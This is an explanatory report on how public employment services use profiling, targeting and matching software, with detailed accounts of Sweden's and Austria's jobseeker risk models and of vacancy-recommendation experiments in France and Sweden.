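# Decision-Support Software in Public Employment Services: Recommendations, Staff Oversight and Assurance

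## What do public employment services decide, and where does software come in?

A public employment service is the government body that registers unemployed people, refers them to vacancies and assigns them support such as training, coaching or subsidised work. Examples include France Travail and VDAB, which serves the Flemish part of Belgium. Some agencies also pay unemployment benefit, while others leave that to a separate body. Only 38% of countries offer the full range of services, including income support, according to *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026), from WAPES, the agencies' world association. Members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies, spend on average 0.41% of GDP on employment programmes and the agencies that run them. Denmark spent about 1.5% in 2023, according to the OECD's *Employment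 services*.

Most of the work of public employment services consists of small decisions about individuals, such as who gets a meeting this week and which course that person goes on. Since the 1990s, agencies have introduced software that supports these decisions by estimating, ranking or sorting, and shows the result to the caseworker, the employee who meets jobseekers and decides on their support (called a counsellor or adviser in some countries). This report calls the category or action shown on the caseworker's screen the recommendation, and a caseworker's decision to depart from it an override.

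### One jobseeker's path

A hypothetical 52-year-old warehouse worker whose employer has closed first registers with the public employment service (PES). *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 32 European agencies, found that jobseekers register online in France, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway, in person in Romania, and through some mixture of the two in most of Europe. The worker enters her education, her past jobs and the work she wants, and every later step draws on that record.

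The agency then assesses how hard it will be for her to find work. This is called profiling, and it sorts jobseekers by their predicted chance of finding a job. Countries use the profile differently, as the cases in the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers* show. VDAB puts jobseekers into colour groups by their estimated chance of work within six months. Its caseworkers give priority to those below 35%, the red group, and to anyone whose record is too thin for an estimate. The others get support as capacity allows. Ireland's agency invites everybody to a group session within three weeks. It then gives more intensive counselling to people over 25 with a low or medium chance of leaving unemployment, and to everyone under 25 whatever their score. In Greece the most job-ready receive an automated action plan instead of counselling sessions. The profile can therefore determine when,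 or whether, the warehouse worker meets a caseworker.

At that first meeting, the caseworker and jobseeker draw up an individual action plan, which lists the agreed steps towards work and the services the agency will provide. The caseworker may refer the jobseeker to a support programme. Software can help here too, with targeting, which means choosing the programme that should help a particular person most. Spain's SEND@ tool does something close to this, using records of past jobseekers to show the caseworker which changes of occupation might improve the jobseeker's prospects.

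Matching software ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, or jobseekers for a vacancy. In the Netherlands, jobseekers mostly search the agency's portal themselves. In Slovenia, a matching engine narrows down the candidates for an employer, and a trained adviser makes the final selection.

Jobseekers who receive benefits usually have to apply for jobs and attend appointments, among other duties. Agencies cannot examine every case closely, so they pick some to check. In Australia and France, software has played a part in this compliance work.

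Her case closes when she leaves the register, ideally for a job. Across the European network, 17% of the people who left for a job in 2024 had been on the register for twelve months or more, the usual threshold for long-term unemployment, down from 22% in 2013. But some people leave because they stop looking. An agency that records only the date of exit cannot tell them from people who found work, and a model that predicts exits will count giving up as a success. Austria and Ireland therefore predict moves into employment. This requires detailed job records, which not every agency can link to its own.

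### Profiling, targeting, matching and checking

Profiling and targeting are easy to confuse, partly because many agencies built profiling systems hoping to assign programmes better. Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, stress that the two need different estimates. Profiling forecasts what will happen to a person, while targeting requires a forecast of what would happen to her under each programme on offer. But each past jobseeker's record shows the result of only one course of action.

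In a made-up example, the warehouse worker has a 30% chance of work within six months without a training course and 32% with it, while a younger clerk has a 50% chance without it and 65% with it. Profiling puts the warehouse worker first because her prospects are worse. The course's treatment effect, meaning the change it causes, is two percentage points for her and fifteen for the clerk, so an agency that wants the largest gain from its last place will give it to the clerk. It might still choose the warehouse worker on grounds of need. Körtner and Bonoli treat that choice as a policy question that cannot be settled by prediction, and they want agencies to discuss it openly.

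Jobseekers ranked high on a profiling, targeting or matching list usually receive an offer of some kind, whereas those ranked high on a list for compliance checks face scrutiny and may lose money.

"Screening candidates" can mean deciding who gets a scarce place on a support programme or deciding whose names go to an employer for a vacancy. The same fact can count in opposite ways in the two decisions. For example, a long gap in employment may move a warehouse worker up the queue for coaching but down the list for a job.

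### Caseworkers, rules and models

Public employment services can sort jobseekers in three ways. A caseworker can assess each person from their record and a conversation. The agency can set fixed rules that assign people to categories by age or some other criterion. Or it can use a statistical model, which estimates a new jobseeker's chances of finding work from the records of earlier jobseekers and gives the result as a risk score.

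Agencies combine software and caseworker judgement in different ways. Greece has used a rules-based tool since November 2018. It places each jobseeker in one of five groups based on answers to about 30 questions, and a caseworker can move the person to another group. In Norway, the computer suggests a category, which takes effect only after a caseworker has assessed and confirmed it. Croatian caseworkers make the final classification with a statistical estimate available. Among the agencies that Jalvingh and colleagues surveyed, only Estonia's reported entirely digital profiling, while four, including the Czech and Hungarian agencies, profiled jobseekers entirely in person.

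With rules, anyone can see why a person was placed in a group, but a rule about age treats all 56-year-olds alike. A model can weigh many characteristics at once and pick up patterns that caseworkers miss. However, it depends heavily on the quality of the data, and neither the caseworker nor the jobseeker can easily see how a given fact changed the score.

Agencies accept that drawback mainly because they have too few staff. Greek caseworkers had an average of 665 clients each in May 2024. The World Bank's *AI in public employment services*, which describes a project to build a profiling model for the Greek agency, reports that over half of Greek jobseekers never meet a caseworker and that a meeting may last less than 15 minutes. Greece's shortage is severe, but staffing pressure is common across Europe. Of the 32 European agencies, 24 said limited staff was a current challenge, 23 cited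 larger caseloads, and 20 had lost staff between 2023 and 2025.

Timing is another reason. Many jobseekers find work with little help, so the hours a coach spends on them are largely wasted (economists call this deadweight). An agency that waits twelve months to see who is still unemployed will know whom to help, but a year late. Even a rough estimate at registration lets it start early. Agencies also want consistency. Two caseworkers in different towns may judge the same person differently, whereas a model gives identical records identical scores. However, any mistake in the model is also repeated in every office.

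None of this guarantees better results for jobseekers. Körtner and Bonoli point out that choosing the best programme for each person cannot improve results much if every available programme has only a moderate effect, and that matching helps only where there are suitable jobs to fill.

### From the 1990s to machine learning

Statistical profiling began in the early 1990s. In the United States, the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system had state agencies predict which claimants would use up their entitlement to unemployment insurance; some states predicted the fraction of the entitlement a person would claim. Australia developed its Job Seeker Classification Instrument in the same period. Körtner and Bonoli cite a 2007 evaluation in which Black and colleagues found that the American programme shortened the time people spent in the insurance system. This is encouraging, but the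 result covers the whole programme, including the services that followed the prediction, so it cannot show how much the score itself contributed. Most other projects published no findings on employment effects.

Targeting came soon afterwards and fared worse. Canada, the United States and Switzerland each built a system to recommend programmes, and all three later dropped them. Germany kept its system, TrEffeR, but for evaluating programmes rather than advising on individuals. In 2002, Colpitts called the Canadian system's predictive models its "Achilles' heel" because they often recommended the same programme for most clients, and when he tried different models their recommendations diverged widely. Builders also still have to group courses under headings such as "computer training" to have enough past cases for an estimate, while the caseworker wants to know which computer course.

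Interest in profiling revived as agencies accumulated larger administrative datasets and machine learning offered more accurate predictions from them. Flanders, for example, adopted a machine-learning model, although older regression methods remained the most common.

### How common the tools are now

In spring 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to agencies in its member and candidate countries, and 41 agencies in 39 countries replied. Of these, 78% had profiling tools and at least 78% had matching tools, but only 34% had tools specifically for targeting. The figures exclude the United States, where statistical profiling started, because it did not take part.

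Artificial intelligence plays a limited part in these decisions. *A new dawn for public employment services* (Brioscú, Lauringson and colleagues, 2024) reports that half of OECD agencies use it, but only about one in five uses it to match jobseekers with vacancies, the most common use, and about one in six uses it for profiling. The total of half also includes agencies that use it for other purposes, such as chatbots.

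In Europe, Jalvingh and colleagues count 19 of 32 agencies as using AI, which they report as 60%. The European Commission's news article *Trends in PES* (2026) put the share at 63% and described the use as profiling or matching. The lower figure is more reliable because Jalvingh and colleagues name the agencies and asked about AI use in any service. Their list includes a matching algorithm in Finland and a chatbot for career information in Austria, while Germany was testing AI for document recognition and internal knowledge management. An agency can therefore count as using AI even if its caseworkers never receive recommendations from it.

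Use is also concentrated in a few agencies. Pieterson (2025), in *Opportunities of AI within PES processes and services*, looked at 11 European agencies chosen for their plans or experience with AI and found 34 projects, 22 of them in regular use. Sweden, France and Flanders had 17 of those 22.

The widest survey, *The World of Public Employment Services 2026*, published by the OECD and WAPES with the Inter-American Development Bank, covers 78 agencies. WAPES reports that 4% of them, or about three, use "AI-enabled tools such as chatbots". Yet 17 European agencies reported AI chatbots to Jalvingh and colleagues. Unless nearly all of those 17 stayed out of the global survey, the two questions must have covered different tools, and the global one probably referred to generative AI, the kind that writes text. Definitions also change over time. Pieterson notes that many applications called AI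 five or ten years earlier are now called "advanced analytics". The label hardly matters for the warehouse worker, because a 1990s regression and a recent machine-learning model can both determine how long she waits for a meeting.

### Why a recommendation needs assurance

Assurance means gathering evidence that a system does what it should, lawfully and fairly, and reporting that evidence to the people who must rely on it, from caseworkers and jobseekers to the ministry that pays. One way to get such evidence is an audit, in which someone independent of those who run the system examines it against stated criteria. Recommendations need assurance even when a person makes the decision. The agencies Pieterson interviewed saw profiling as a natural first use of AI partly because it only supports decisions, but caseworkers are often badly placed to notice faults. A caseworker sees one jobseeker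 at a time, perhaps for a quarter of an hour, and cannot tell from a single case that the scores run too low for older women, say, or for one region. The outcome that would prove a score wrong comes months later. Some recommendations also take effect before any caseworker looks at them. A Flemish jobseeker with a wrongly optimistic score drops down the order of contact, and the caseworker who might have corrected it may not speak to him for months. Finding such errors requires comparing a large number of recommendations with what later happened to the people concerned.

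## How is a jobseeker's risk score calculated and turned into a recommendation?

Sweden's public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, introduced a profiling tool in March 2020, and researchers have since published its inputs, its calculations and most of its cut-offs. The main account is *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), an economist's study of what happened when caseworkers overrode its recommendations.

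To build such a tool, an agency chooses an outcome to predict, collects data on its jobseekers, fits a model to past cases and sets the cut-offs that turn each risk score into a recommendation. In Sweden, a high score means good job prospects.

The Swedish tool has three categories. "Independent search" means looking for work alone with the agency's digital services. "Job search assistance" means coaching, CV help and interview practice from a private firm. "Intensive support" covers vocational training, language courses or a closer assessment at a local office. Private firms took over most of the coaching after a political agreement in 2019. Caseworkers were left mainly with deciding who should get it, and Arbetsförmedlingen wanted a tool to steer that decision.

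### Choosing the outcome

The agency set out to predict whether a person would find a job on their own within six months, but the model estimates a separate probability for each of 14 outcomes, according to *Krom*, an evaluation of the pilot by the Swedish government's labour market research institute (Bennmarker, Lundin and colleagues, 2021). Twelve outcomes combine four ways of leaving the register (a permanent job, a temporary or part-time job, education, and work with support) with three periods: under 180 days, 180 to 365 days, and 365 to 545 days. The other two cover everyone else, including people who die.

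Only two of the 14 classes enter the score: a permanent job within 180 days, and a temporary or part-time job within 180 days. Rambjer describes the same pair as full-time and part-time work. The agency also counts leaving the register to start a degree as a good result, but the chance of a jobseeker doing so in month three adds nothing to her score, and neither does the chance of her finding a job in month seven. An agency concerned mainly with year-long unemployment could have included the classes up to 365 days, and the same model might then have ranked jobseekers differently.

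### The 26 inputs

The model takes in 26 facts about each person. Bennmarker and colleagues print the full list, which falls into four groups.

| Group | Inputs |
|---|---|
| The person | Age, gender, country of birth, disability, level of education, field of education |
| The job sought | Occupation, education for it, experience in it, full-time or part-time, whether also looking abroad |
| History with the agency | Registration date, registration category, number of past programmes and decisions over ten years, days spent in them, length of the current or latest registration, days since the latest one, whether applying for unemployment insurance |
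| Where the person lives | Municipality, postcode, and six figures for the postcode: unemployment, median income, share with upper-secondary education, household types, share of non-European citizens, share of Nordic citizens |

Eight of the 26 inputs describe the area where a jobseeker lives, so neighbours share all eight. The agency did not intend to rely on postcodes this heavily. Rambjer reports the agency's 2020 explanation that the developers could use only variables held in a single database and could not verify what jobseekers entered about themselves. With so little information on individuals, the model relied on area averages, which limited its ability to distinguish between people living in the same area.

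Swedish jobseekers answer standard questions, online or at the first meeting, about their earnings over the past year, their Swedish skills, any obstacles to commuting and whether they expect to find a job within three months. None of these answers is among the 26 inputs, so the model uses the median income of a person's postcode even though the person's own earnings are in the caseworker's notes.

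The last of those questions may be the most serious omission. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) reports that the Danish agency tested many factors and found that the jobseeker's own estimate of how long unemployment would last was the best predictor. But jobseekers who want to join a programme, or avoid one, can slant their answers. A Swedish manager told the researchers that the assessment should rest on "actual data that we actually know" and not on what the agency asks people. The objection has some merit, but it applies equally to the occupation and experience that jobseekers already enter.

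### Training on past cases

Berman and colleagues describe the Swedish model as a neural network trained on 1.1 million profiles from a ten-year period. Each profile contains one jobseeker's data at one moment. The network multiplies the inputs by numerical weights, combines the results, passes them through further layers of the same kind and produces a probability for each outcome. During training, a program compares these probabilities with each past jobseeker's recorded outcome and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating the process many times.

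The finished network can pick up combinations of factors, for example that a long gap since the last job matters more in one occupation than in another. But no single weight represents "age" or "education", so nobody can tell from the weights why a jobseeker received a particular score. Berman and colleagues asked to examine the model itself, but the agency refused, citing the risks of people manipulating their inputs and of cyberattacks.

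Training the model also depends on records of who found work, and the Swedish records had large gaps. When agency staff checked case files by hand, 20–25% contained notes of a job or full-time studies missing from the registry. Suppose the registry shows that 40 out of 100 past jobseekers left for work or study, but another 22 did so without being recorded. The true figure is then 62, and the model is trained with 22 successes counted as failures.

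If gaps in the records of who found work were spread evenly over all jobseekers, they would lower every score but leave the ranking roughly unchanged. Uneven gaps do more harm. For example, if young people are less likely to tell the agency when they find a job, the model will underestimate their prospects, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

Many past jobseekers received coaching or training, so the registry records their outcomes with that help. A model fitted to these outcomes cannot reliably estimate how people would have managed on their own, which is what the agency wanted to know.

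### Why the score is not a percentage

The tool adds the two probabilities. If the network gives someone a 0.20 chance of a permanent job within 180 days and a 0.15 chance of a temporary or part-time one, the score is 0.35. Many people would read that as a 35% chance of work. Rambjer warns against doing so, because the score is a sum of two predictions. For any two events A and B, the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

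A person might take a part-time job in month two and a full-time one in month five. If the chance of both is 0.05 and the chance of at least one is 0.30, adding the chances of each job gives 0.35, because the sum counts the overlap twice. Sums of overlapping chances can exceed 1, as when chances of 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1.

Bennmarker and colleagues nevertheless call the Swedish score an estimated probability, and their list of outcomes supports this. The 14 classes look mutually exclusive, with each past jobseeker in exactly one. If so, the sum is a legitimate estimate of the chance of landing in either class. Rambjer's own remark that the score runs from 0 to 1 fits this reading better than it fits two overlapping events.

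Even on that reading, 0.35 is not the chance of work for the person at the desk, because the agency trained the network only on people who had just registered, and it scores everyone as if they had just registered too. One input records the length of the current or latest registration, but the training data contained nobody who was a year into a spell of unemployment. In the historical data that Bennmarker and colleagues examined, the chance of a job fell from about 40% at registration to about 10% after two years. Someone who has been unemployed for two years can therefore get a score far above their real chance, although the missing job records lower all the scores. The score is more useful for ranking people who have been unemployed for the same length of time.

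### The 2022 cut-offs

Arbetsförmedlingen handled time unemployed outside the model, by changing the cut-off as the weeks passed. Rambjer sets out the rules for 2022. From 1 January to 7 September, the cut-off was 0.2 for everyone up to day 250 of unemployment. From 8 September, it stayed at 0.2 only up to day 180 and then rose with the length of the spell. Anyone who scored above the cut-off got a recommendation for independent search. Anyone who scored below 0.2 got intensive support, however long they had been out of work. People with scores between 0.2 and the rising cut-off got job search assistance. Hardly anyone could get this assistance early in a spell, because the cut-off was still 0.2.

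In a made-up example, two jobseekers, a cook and a shop assistant, have risk scores of 0.15 and 0.35, and neither score changes.

| Jobseeker | Time of scoring | Cut-off | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, 0.15 | Day 30 | 0.2 | Intensive support |
| Shop assistant, 0.35 | Day 30 | 0.2 | Independent search |
| Shop assistant, 0.35 | Day 200, before 8 September | 0.2 | Independent search |
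| Shop assistant, 0.35 | Late in the spell, after 8 September | Above 0.35 | Job search assistance |

Only the date and the length of the shop assistant's unemployment differ between the second row and the last. Rambjer plots the rising cut-off as a line without listing its values, so the exact day it passes 0.35 is uncertain, but it was probably soon after day 180. Among the cases scored between 8 September and the end of the year, 5,368 were past day 180, and the tool recommended job search assistance 4,953 times, so the cut-off must have risen steeply.

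Some groups with weak ties to the labour market, such as long-term unemployed young people and newly arrived immigrants, had less restrictive cut-offs. For scores close to a boundary, the software sometimes switched the recommendation at random, which let researchers compare similar people with and without the coaching.

No statistical method determines where a cut-off belongs. Berman and colleagues describe the Swedish cut-offs as political or administrative decisions that depend on resources and on how many participants the agency wants. For roughly the first two months of the 2020 pilot, the cut-offs kept anyone with less than 90 days on the register out of the coaching programme. The agency then changed them, and changed them again in December.

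The programme had aimed for an average of 6,500 participants a month in 2020 and got just under 3,000. The design of the tool was part of the reason. It rated more than 90% of the new registrants it scored as too close to the labour market to need coaching. Of the people already on the register who were scored, 37% were judged suitable, but caseworkers were swamped with new cases in the pandemic and scored far fewer people from this group. Caseworkers also rejected many of the tool's recommendations.

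The score also affected the coaching firms' income. The tool sorted people recommended for coaching into levels A, B and C, from best to worst prospects. In the pilot, firms were paid 20,300 kronor for a successful result at level A and 38,000 at level C, to stop them from concentrating on the easiest clients. Bennmarker and colleagues doubt that prospects differed enough between the levels to justify the difference in payment. Two-fifths of participants had been unemployed for more than two years, and by then most people's chances are similarly low, whichever level the tool put them in.

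### What appears on the screen

Caseworkers saw the category but not the score. A jobseeker scoring 0.19 and another scoring 0.02 both appeared as cases for intensive support, and the caseworker could not see that the first had narrowly missed independent search. At the first meeting, usually within two weeks of registration, the caseworker could correct the inputs and run the model again. The recommendation changed in 5% of these reruns.

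Caseworkers could depart from the recommendation, but they needed a committee's approval to send someone to job search assistance when the tool had recommended something else.

Caseworkers and jobseekers also got a partial explanation. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a linguistic analysis of the agency's decision letters, caseworkers saw a ranked list of ten factors and jobseekers were told the top four. (Rambjer mentions such a ranking only for the version introduced in 2023.) Time unemployed always came first. A technique called LIME ranked the others by building a simple model that imitates the neural network on cases similar to the one in question, then taking each factor's importance from that model.

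This can mislead jobseekers, because LIME ranks influences on the score while the letter presents them as reasons for the category. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives the example of a 50-year-old, unemployed for two weeks, whose score of 0.40 put him in the group closest to the labour market. If his age lowered his score, it will still be on the list, and he will reasonably conclude that being 50 helped put him in that group.

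### The version in use since April 2023

Arbetsförmedlingen found that its first model classified 68% of past cases correctly, a modest gain over the 57% for random classification. Berman and colleagues add that flagging every jobseeker as in need of help would have been 82% accurate, since most people in the data did not find work within six months. The agency's internal auditors and Bennmarker and colleagues had also found faults in the model, mainly in how it handled time unemployed. The agency replaced it in April 2023.

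The new model is a survival model, according to Arbetsförmedlingen's (2023) final report to the government on the reform of its services. Such models, first developed to study how long patients live, estimate how the chance of an event changes over time. Here the event is leaving the register for a job. Time registered is now an input, and the agency trained the model on everyone on the register, including people who had been registered for a long time. The shop assistant's 200 days would therefore directly lower her estimated chance of leaving for a job. The old system kept her score the same and moved the cutoff instead.

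The agency also says that the new model estimates a person's chances of finding work without support programmes. This addresses a problem in the first design. If people with poor prospects had received a lot of effective help in the past, the records would show them finding jobs, so the model would rate similar people as having good prospects and the tool would advise against giving them the help that had worked. It is hard to judge from outcomes alone how well the correction works, because nobody can observe how a person who took a course would have done without it.

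Accuracy on the agency's measure rose to 74.9%. The agency also checked whether the estimated chances matched the share of people who found jobs, overall and within several groups, and reported a good match with some small deviations. These are the developer's tests of its own product, but they are more than it published for the first version, whose results covered only whether a jobseeker needed help and not whether the tool had picked the right kind.

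Jobseekers still fall into three groups: those who should manage with digital services, those suited to coaching (again at levels A, B and C) and those who need a closer assessment or deeper support. Caseworkers now see a ranked list of the factors that mattered most and can override the recommendation in any direction without a committee. Rambjer described this version as current in October 2025. Since January 2025, Arbetsförmedlingen has also published ratings of coaching firms that compare each firm's results with what a similar model predicted for its clients.

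The agency planned models for 2024 to 2026 that would recommend programmes according to what works best for each person. That would be targeting, whereas both Swedish models only profile jobseekers.

### Austria's two forecasts

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, designed its system, AMAS, differently. According to *AMS Algorithm on trial* (Allhutter, Fischer and Mager, 2020), the AMS had been testing AMAS since the end of 2018 and planned to use it fully from 2021, but it became the subject of a court case.

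When a person registered, AMAS calculated an "integration chance", a score on which high again means good prospects. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* describes the inputs as the person's labour market history and personal characteristics. The Swedish agency used one network for everybody, but the AMS built separate variants of its model for people whose records were likely to be misleading. Immigrants, for instance, may have years of work abroad that Austrian records lack, and young adults often have short, broken employment histories. A variant for such people can give less weight to the missing years, but it also has less information to use.

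AMAS defined re-employment over both a short and a longer period, and so produced two forecasts. Sweden used a single six-month forecast to separate people who needed no help from people who needed the most. A short forecast is good at finding people who will soon leave the register anyway. A longer forecast can separate someone who needs eight months to find work from someone who may never find it, which a short forecast does poorly because both people will still be unemployed when its period ends.

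The system used its forecasts to sort jobseekers into three groups by their prospects. Each group was to get a different share of the training resources, so the boundaries between groups mattered to jobseekers as much as the Swedish cut-offs did. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) write in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* that the AMS wanted to make counselling more efficient and its programmes more effective. Their subtitle, "How Austerity Politics Are Made Effective", indicates that they saw the system as serving austerity.

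### Points, trees and machine learning

Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument is simpler than a neural network or survival model. It is a questionnaire in which each answer carries a fixed number of points, and a high total means poor prospects, the reverse of the Swedish and Austrian scales. In a made-up example, two years without work might add ten points, having no car four and unfinished schooling five, for a total of 19. The jobseeker can check the sum and dispute an item. The drawback is that each answer usually counts the same whatever the others are, so having no car adds four points whether the jobseeker lives in the middle of a city or in a remote area.

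A decision tree handles such combinations and stays readable. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* describes one that Denmark has used, with only five variables. The tree first separates people by whether they are confident of finding a job. Everyone who is not confident gets an 83% risk of continued unemployment, however much they differ in other ways. For the rest, the tree uses age, past employment and migration status to assign one of three risk levels.

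Machine-learning tools, such as the Flemish model and the one planned for Greece, instead search large datasets for combinations of factors that no designer would think to write down. The gain in accuracy varies. Before its neural network, Arbetsförmedlingen tried a simple linear model with ten factors, which Berman and colleagues report was 66% accurate, two percentage points below the network. The two models were tested on predicting different things, so the gap is only a rough guide. But both relied on the same patchy records, which left the more elaborate model limited room to do better.

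## How does software match jobseekers to vacancies?

Matching software scores each pairing of a jobseeker and a vacancy, sorts the pairings by score, and shows the top of the list to the jobseeker, a caseworker or an employer. It affects which jobs the warehouse worker hears about and, in some agencies, which employers hear about her. The score can come from comparing the jobseeker's skills and preferences with the advert's requirements, or from a model trained on earlier jobseekers' clicks and applications or on the hires that followed.

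### From a CV and an advert to a ranked list

CVs and adverts are mostly free text. The warehouse worker may write that she drove reach trucks, while the employer wants a forklift operator, so the software first has to identify the skills in each document. France Travail uses automatic CV analysis for this, according to the OECD's *Improving Public Employment Services through Artificial Intelligence in France and Greece*. Its LegO tool checks adverts for unlawful wording, with a stated accuracy of 82%. The Japanese labour research institute JILPT (2025) reports that staff still correct rejected adverts by hand and handle those the tool cannot process.

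Next, the software translates these phrases into codes from a shared list of occupations and skills, so that it can treat "reach truck" and "forklift" as closely related. One such list is O*NET, an American database that describes over 1,000 occupations by more than 450 characteristics. Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025), in *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, used it to build a recommender for jobseekers in Zurich. They tested each participant on twelve of the characteristics, including reading comprehension, stress tolerance and perceptual speed, and calculated the straight-line distance between the results and each occupation's requirements. If a person scores 3 and 5 on two skills and the occupation requires 4 and 3, the distance is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. Half of the ranking score came from this distance, and the other half from a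 comparison of the person's previous occupation with the new one.

Mistakes in these early steps carry through to the end. If the CV analysis misses the warehouse worker's forklift licence, every forklift vacancy will score too low for her, and she will see no explanation on her screen.

The score can be simple. France Travail bases its matching on ELISE, a commercial product that several other agencies also use. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified version built with the agency's own weights. Each criterion gets a value between 0 (no fit) and 1 (full fit), and the score is the weighted sum.

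| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.332 |
| Skills in the occupation | 0.332 |
| Location and willingness to travel | 0.1 |
| Lowest wage the person will accept | 0.066 |
| Diploma, working hours, driving licence, languages, experience | 0.033 each |
| Duration and type of contract | 0.003 |

In a made-up example, a warehouse job fits a jobseeker on everything except that it is too far away, which takes 0.1 off its score, and pays too little, which takes off 0.066. It scores about 0.83. A nearby shop job fits on everything except the occupation and half of the skills, and scores about 0.50. The warehouse job ranks well above the shop job even though she cannot get to it. The agency's real system limits this problem by excluding vacancies that fit badly on location.

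### Criteria, clicks or hires

A score built on stated criteria is easy to explain, and the jobseeker can change it by changing her answers. But it is a weak guide to whether the employer would hire her. It also favours jobs close to the occupation she named, which doesn't help her if that occupation is shrinking or never suited her.

Software that learns from clicks does without the CV and the advert text altogether. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching*, built such a system with Arbetsförmedlingen for Platsbanken, Sweden's largest online job board. Every day, it took the record of who had clicked on which vacancy over the previous 30 days and worked out 128 numbers for each user and each vacancy. Multiplying a user's numbers by a vacancy's and adding the results gives the score, and the system chose the numbers so that pairs with a click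 scored high. In practice, if people who clicked on the same warehouse adverts as our jobseeker also clicked on an advert for bus drivers, that advert moves up her list. (This is called collaborative filtering.)

This method cannot help newcomers. The Swedish system made suggestions only to people who had clicked on at least three vacancies in the period. The method also favours adverts that are already popular, where competition is stiffest. Belot, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*, add that tools based on past search behaviour are bad at suggesting jobs a person would never have thought of. The Swedish data only partly support this, because the recommended jobs were, on average, further from the user's stated occupation than the jobs users clicked on without help.

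A jobseeker may click on an advert out of curiosity. An application is better evidence that she wants the job, but it gives little indication of whether she will get it. Past hires are more informative about that, and Bied and colleagues trained a neural network on 75,744 recorded hires from one French region. They trained it to score the vacancy that led to each person's job above vacancies that did not. The agency's records may miss some hires, as Sweden's did, so the researchers added hires from a national register of hiring declarations when they could link them to an advert. Even a complete record would contain only employers' past choices, including any prejudice in them. A jobseeker also may not want the job she is most likely to get.

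The French criteria score and the hire-based score rank vacancies very differently. On average, the vacancy ranked first by predicted hiring was 2,027th by stated criteria, and the one ranked first by criteria was 4,403rd by predicted hiring. An applicant had an estimated 2% chance of success with the median vacancy recommended on criteria, compared with 6% for the median hire-based recommendation.

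### Combining what people want with what they can get

Bied and colleagues used a model of job search to work out how the two should be combined. Let *a* be the chance that a jobseeker applies once she sees a vacancy, and *p* the chance that she gets the job if she applies. Under the model's assumptions, the value to her of seeing the vacancy is proportional to:

value = p × [−ln(1 − a)]

The logarithm gives extra weight to vacancies that people are very likely to apply for, because in the model a strong inclination to apply means the job would be a large improvement for them. Three invented vacancies show how the rankings can differ.

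| Vacancy | Chance of applying (a) | Chance of success (p) | Chance of a hire (a × p) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office job | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Packing job | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Depot manager | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.028 |

A system trained on applications would rank the office job above the packing job, although the packing job is worth about twice as much to her. A system trained on hires would rank the packing job and the depot manager's job equally. In the French data, people applied to fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw, and when the application rate *a* is that small, −ln(1 − a) is almost equal to *a*. Ranking by the chance of a hire therefore comes close to the best ranking in practice.

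The model assumes that jobseekers know their chances when they decide whether to apply, which is doubtful. In Belot and colleagues' survey in the Netherlands, jobseekers' estimates of their prospects in alternative occupations had almost no relation to their real prospects. If people apply for the wrong jobs because they misjudge their chances, a system trained on their applications will learn the same mistakes.

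Two field experiments with France Travail compared the designs. In March 2022, Bied and colleagues emailed 102,314 jobseekers, and the 18,947 who opened the survey each saw ten vacancies chosen by one of five methods. Jobseekers clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies chosen on stated criteria. The most successful method kept the half of the vacancies with the highest predicted chance of a hire and sorted them by stated criteria. Its click rate was 0.64 percentage points higher. In June 2023, with 30,973 participants, the researchers added two systems, one trained on applications and one that combined predicted hiring with stated preferences and predicted applications. Both drew roughly twice as many applications as the criteria-based list.

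Hires were too rare to show clearly which method worked best. There were only three in the first experiment. In the second, the criteria-based list led to about four hires per 10,000 recommendations, and only one other method did better by a margin that was at least weakly significant. Because every participant received recommendations, the experiments can be used to rank the methods but not to tell whether any of them gets more people into work.

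### Do recommendations get people into work?

The largest test was in Sweden, where Le Barbanchon and colleagues randomly chose half of Platsbanken's eligible users to see a box headed "Suggestions for you" from April 2021 to March 2022. They also randomly excluded half of the vacancies from the box. The experiment covered 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. Users with the box clicked 44% more on the vacancies recommended to them and 1% less on others, and their total number of applications barely changed.

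The researchers could link the clicks to employment records for about 245,000 users who had registered with the agency. Of those without the box, 60.5% found work. The box raised this by 0.4 percentage points, or 0.7%, which is about 500 extra people in work among the roughly 122,000 who could see it. The chance of working at a particular recommended workplace rose by 10%. (Another abstract by Le Barbanchon and colleagues gives 0.6% instead of 0.7%, and 5% instead of 10%.) The gain is small, but the box is only a few lines at the bottom of a web page and costs almost nothing to show to one more person. Firms with more recommended vacancies did not hire measurably more people, although the test was too weak to rule out a small increase.

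France Travail's site La Bonne Boîte ("the right firm") points people to employers instead of adverts. It uses administrative records to predict which establishments will soon hire in a given occupation, whether or not they have advertised. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, emailed about 500,000 jobseekers with links to specific firms and used about 300,000 others as a comparison group. The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term contracts by 1%.

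The main obstacle was that few people acted on the advice. The researchers estimated that about 7% applied to a firm recommended to them, only one percentage point more than would have done so without the recommendation. About one in 143 of those extra applications succeeded, 2.7 times the rate for applications to the average firm on the site. Applications in a person's own occupation were 1.5 times as likely to succeed as those in a neighbouring one.

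Smaller trials of occupational advice report much larger effects. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing advice to jobseekers at low cost*, invited about 300 British jobseekers to twelve weekly sessions at a computer, where half of them used a search page that suggested related occupations. That half got over 40% more job interviews on average than the rest. The trial was too small to measure reliably whether the page also helped people find jobs, and it lacked the administrative records needed to do so.

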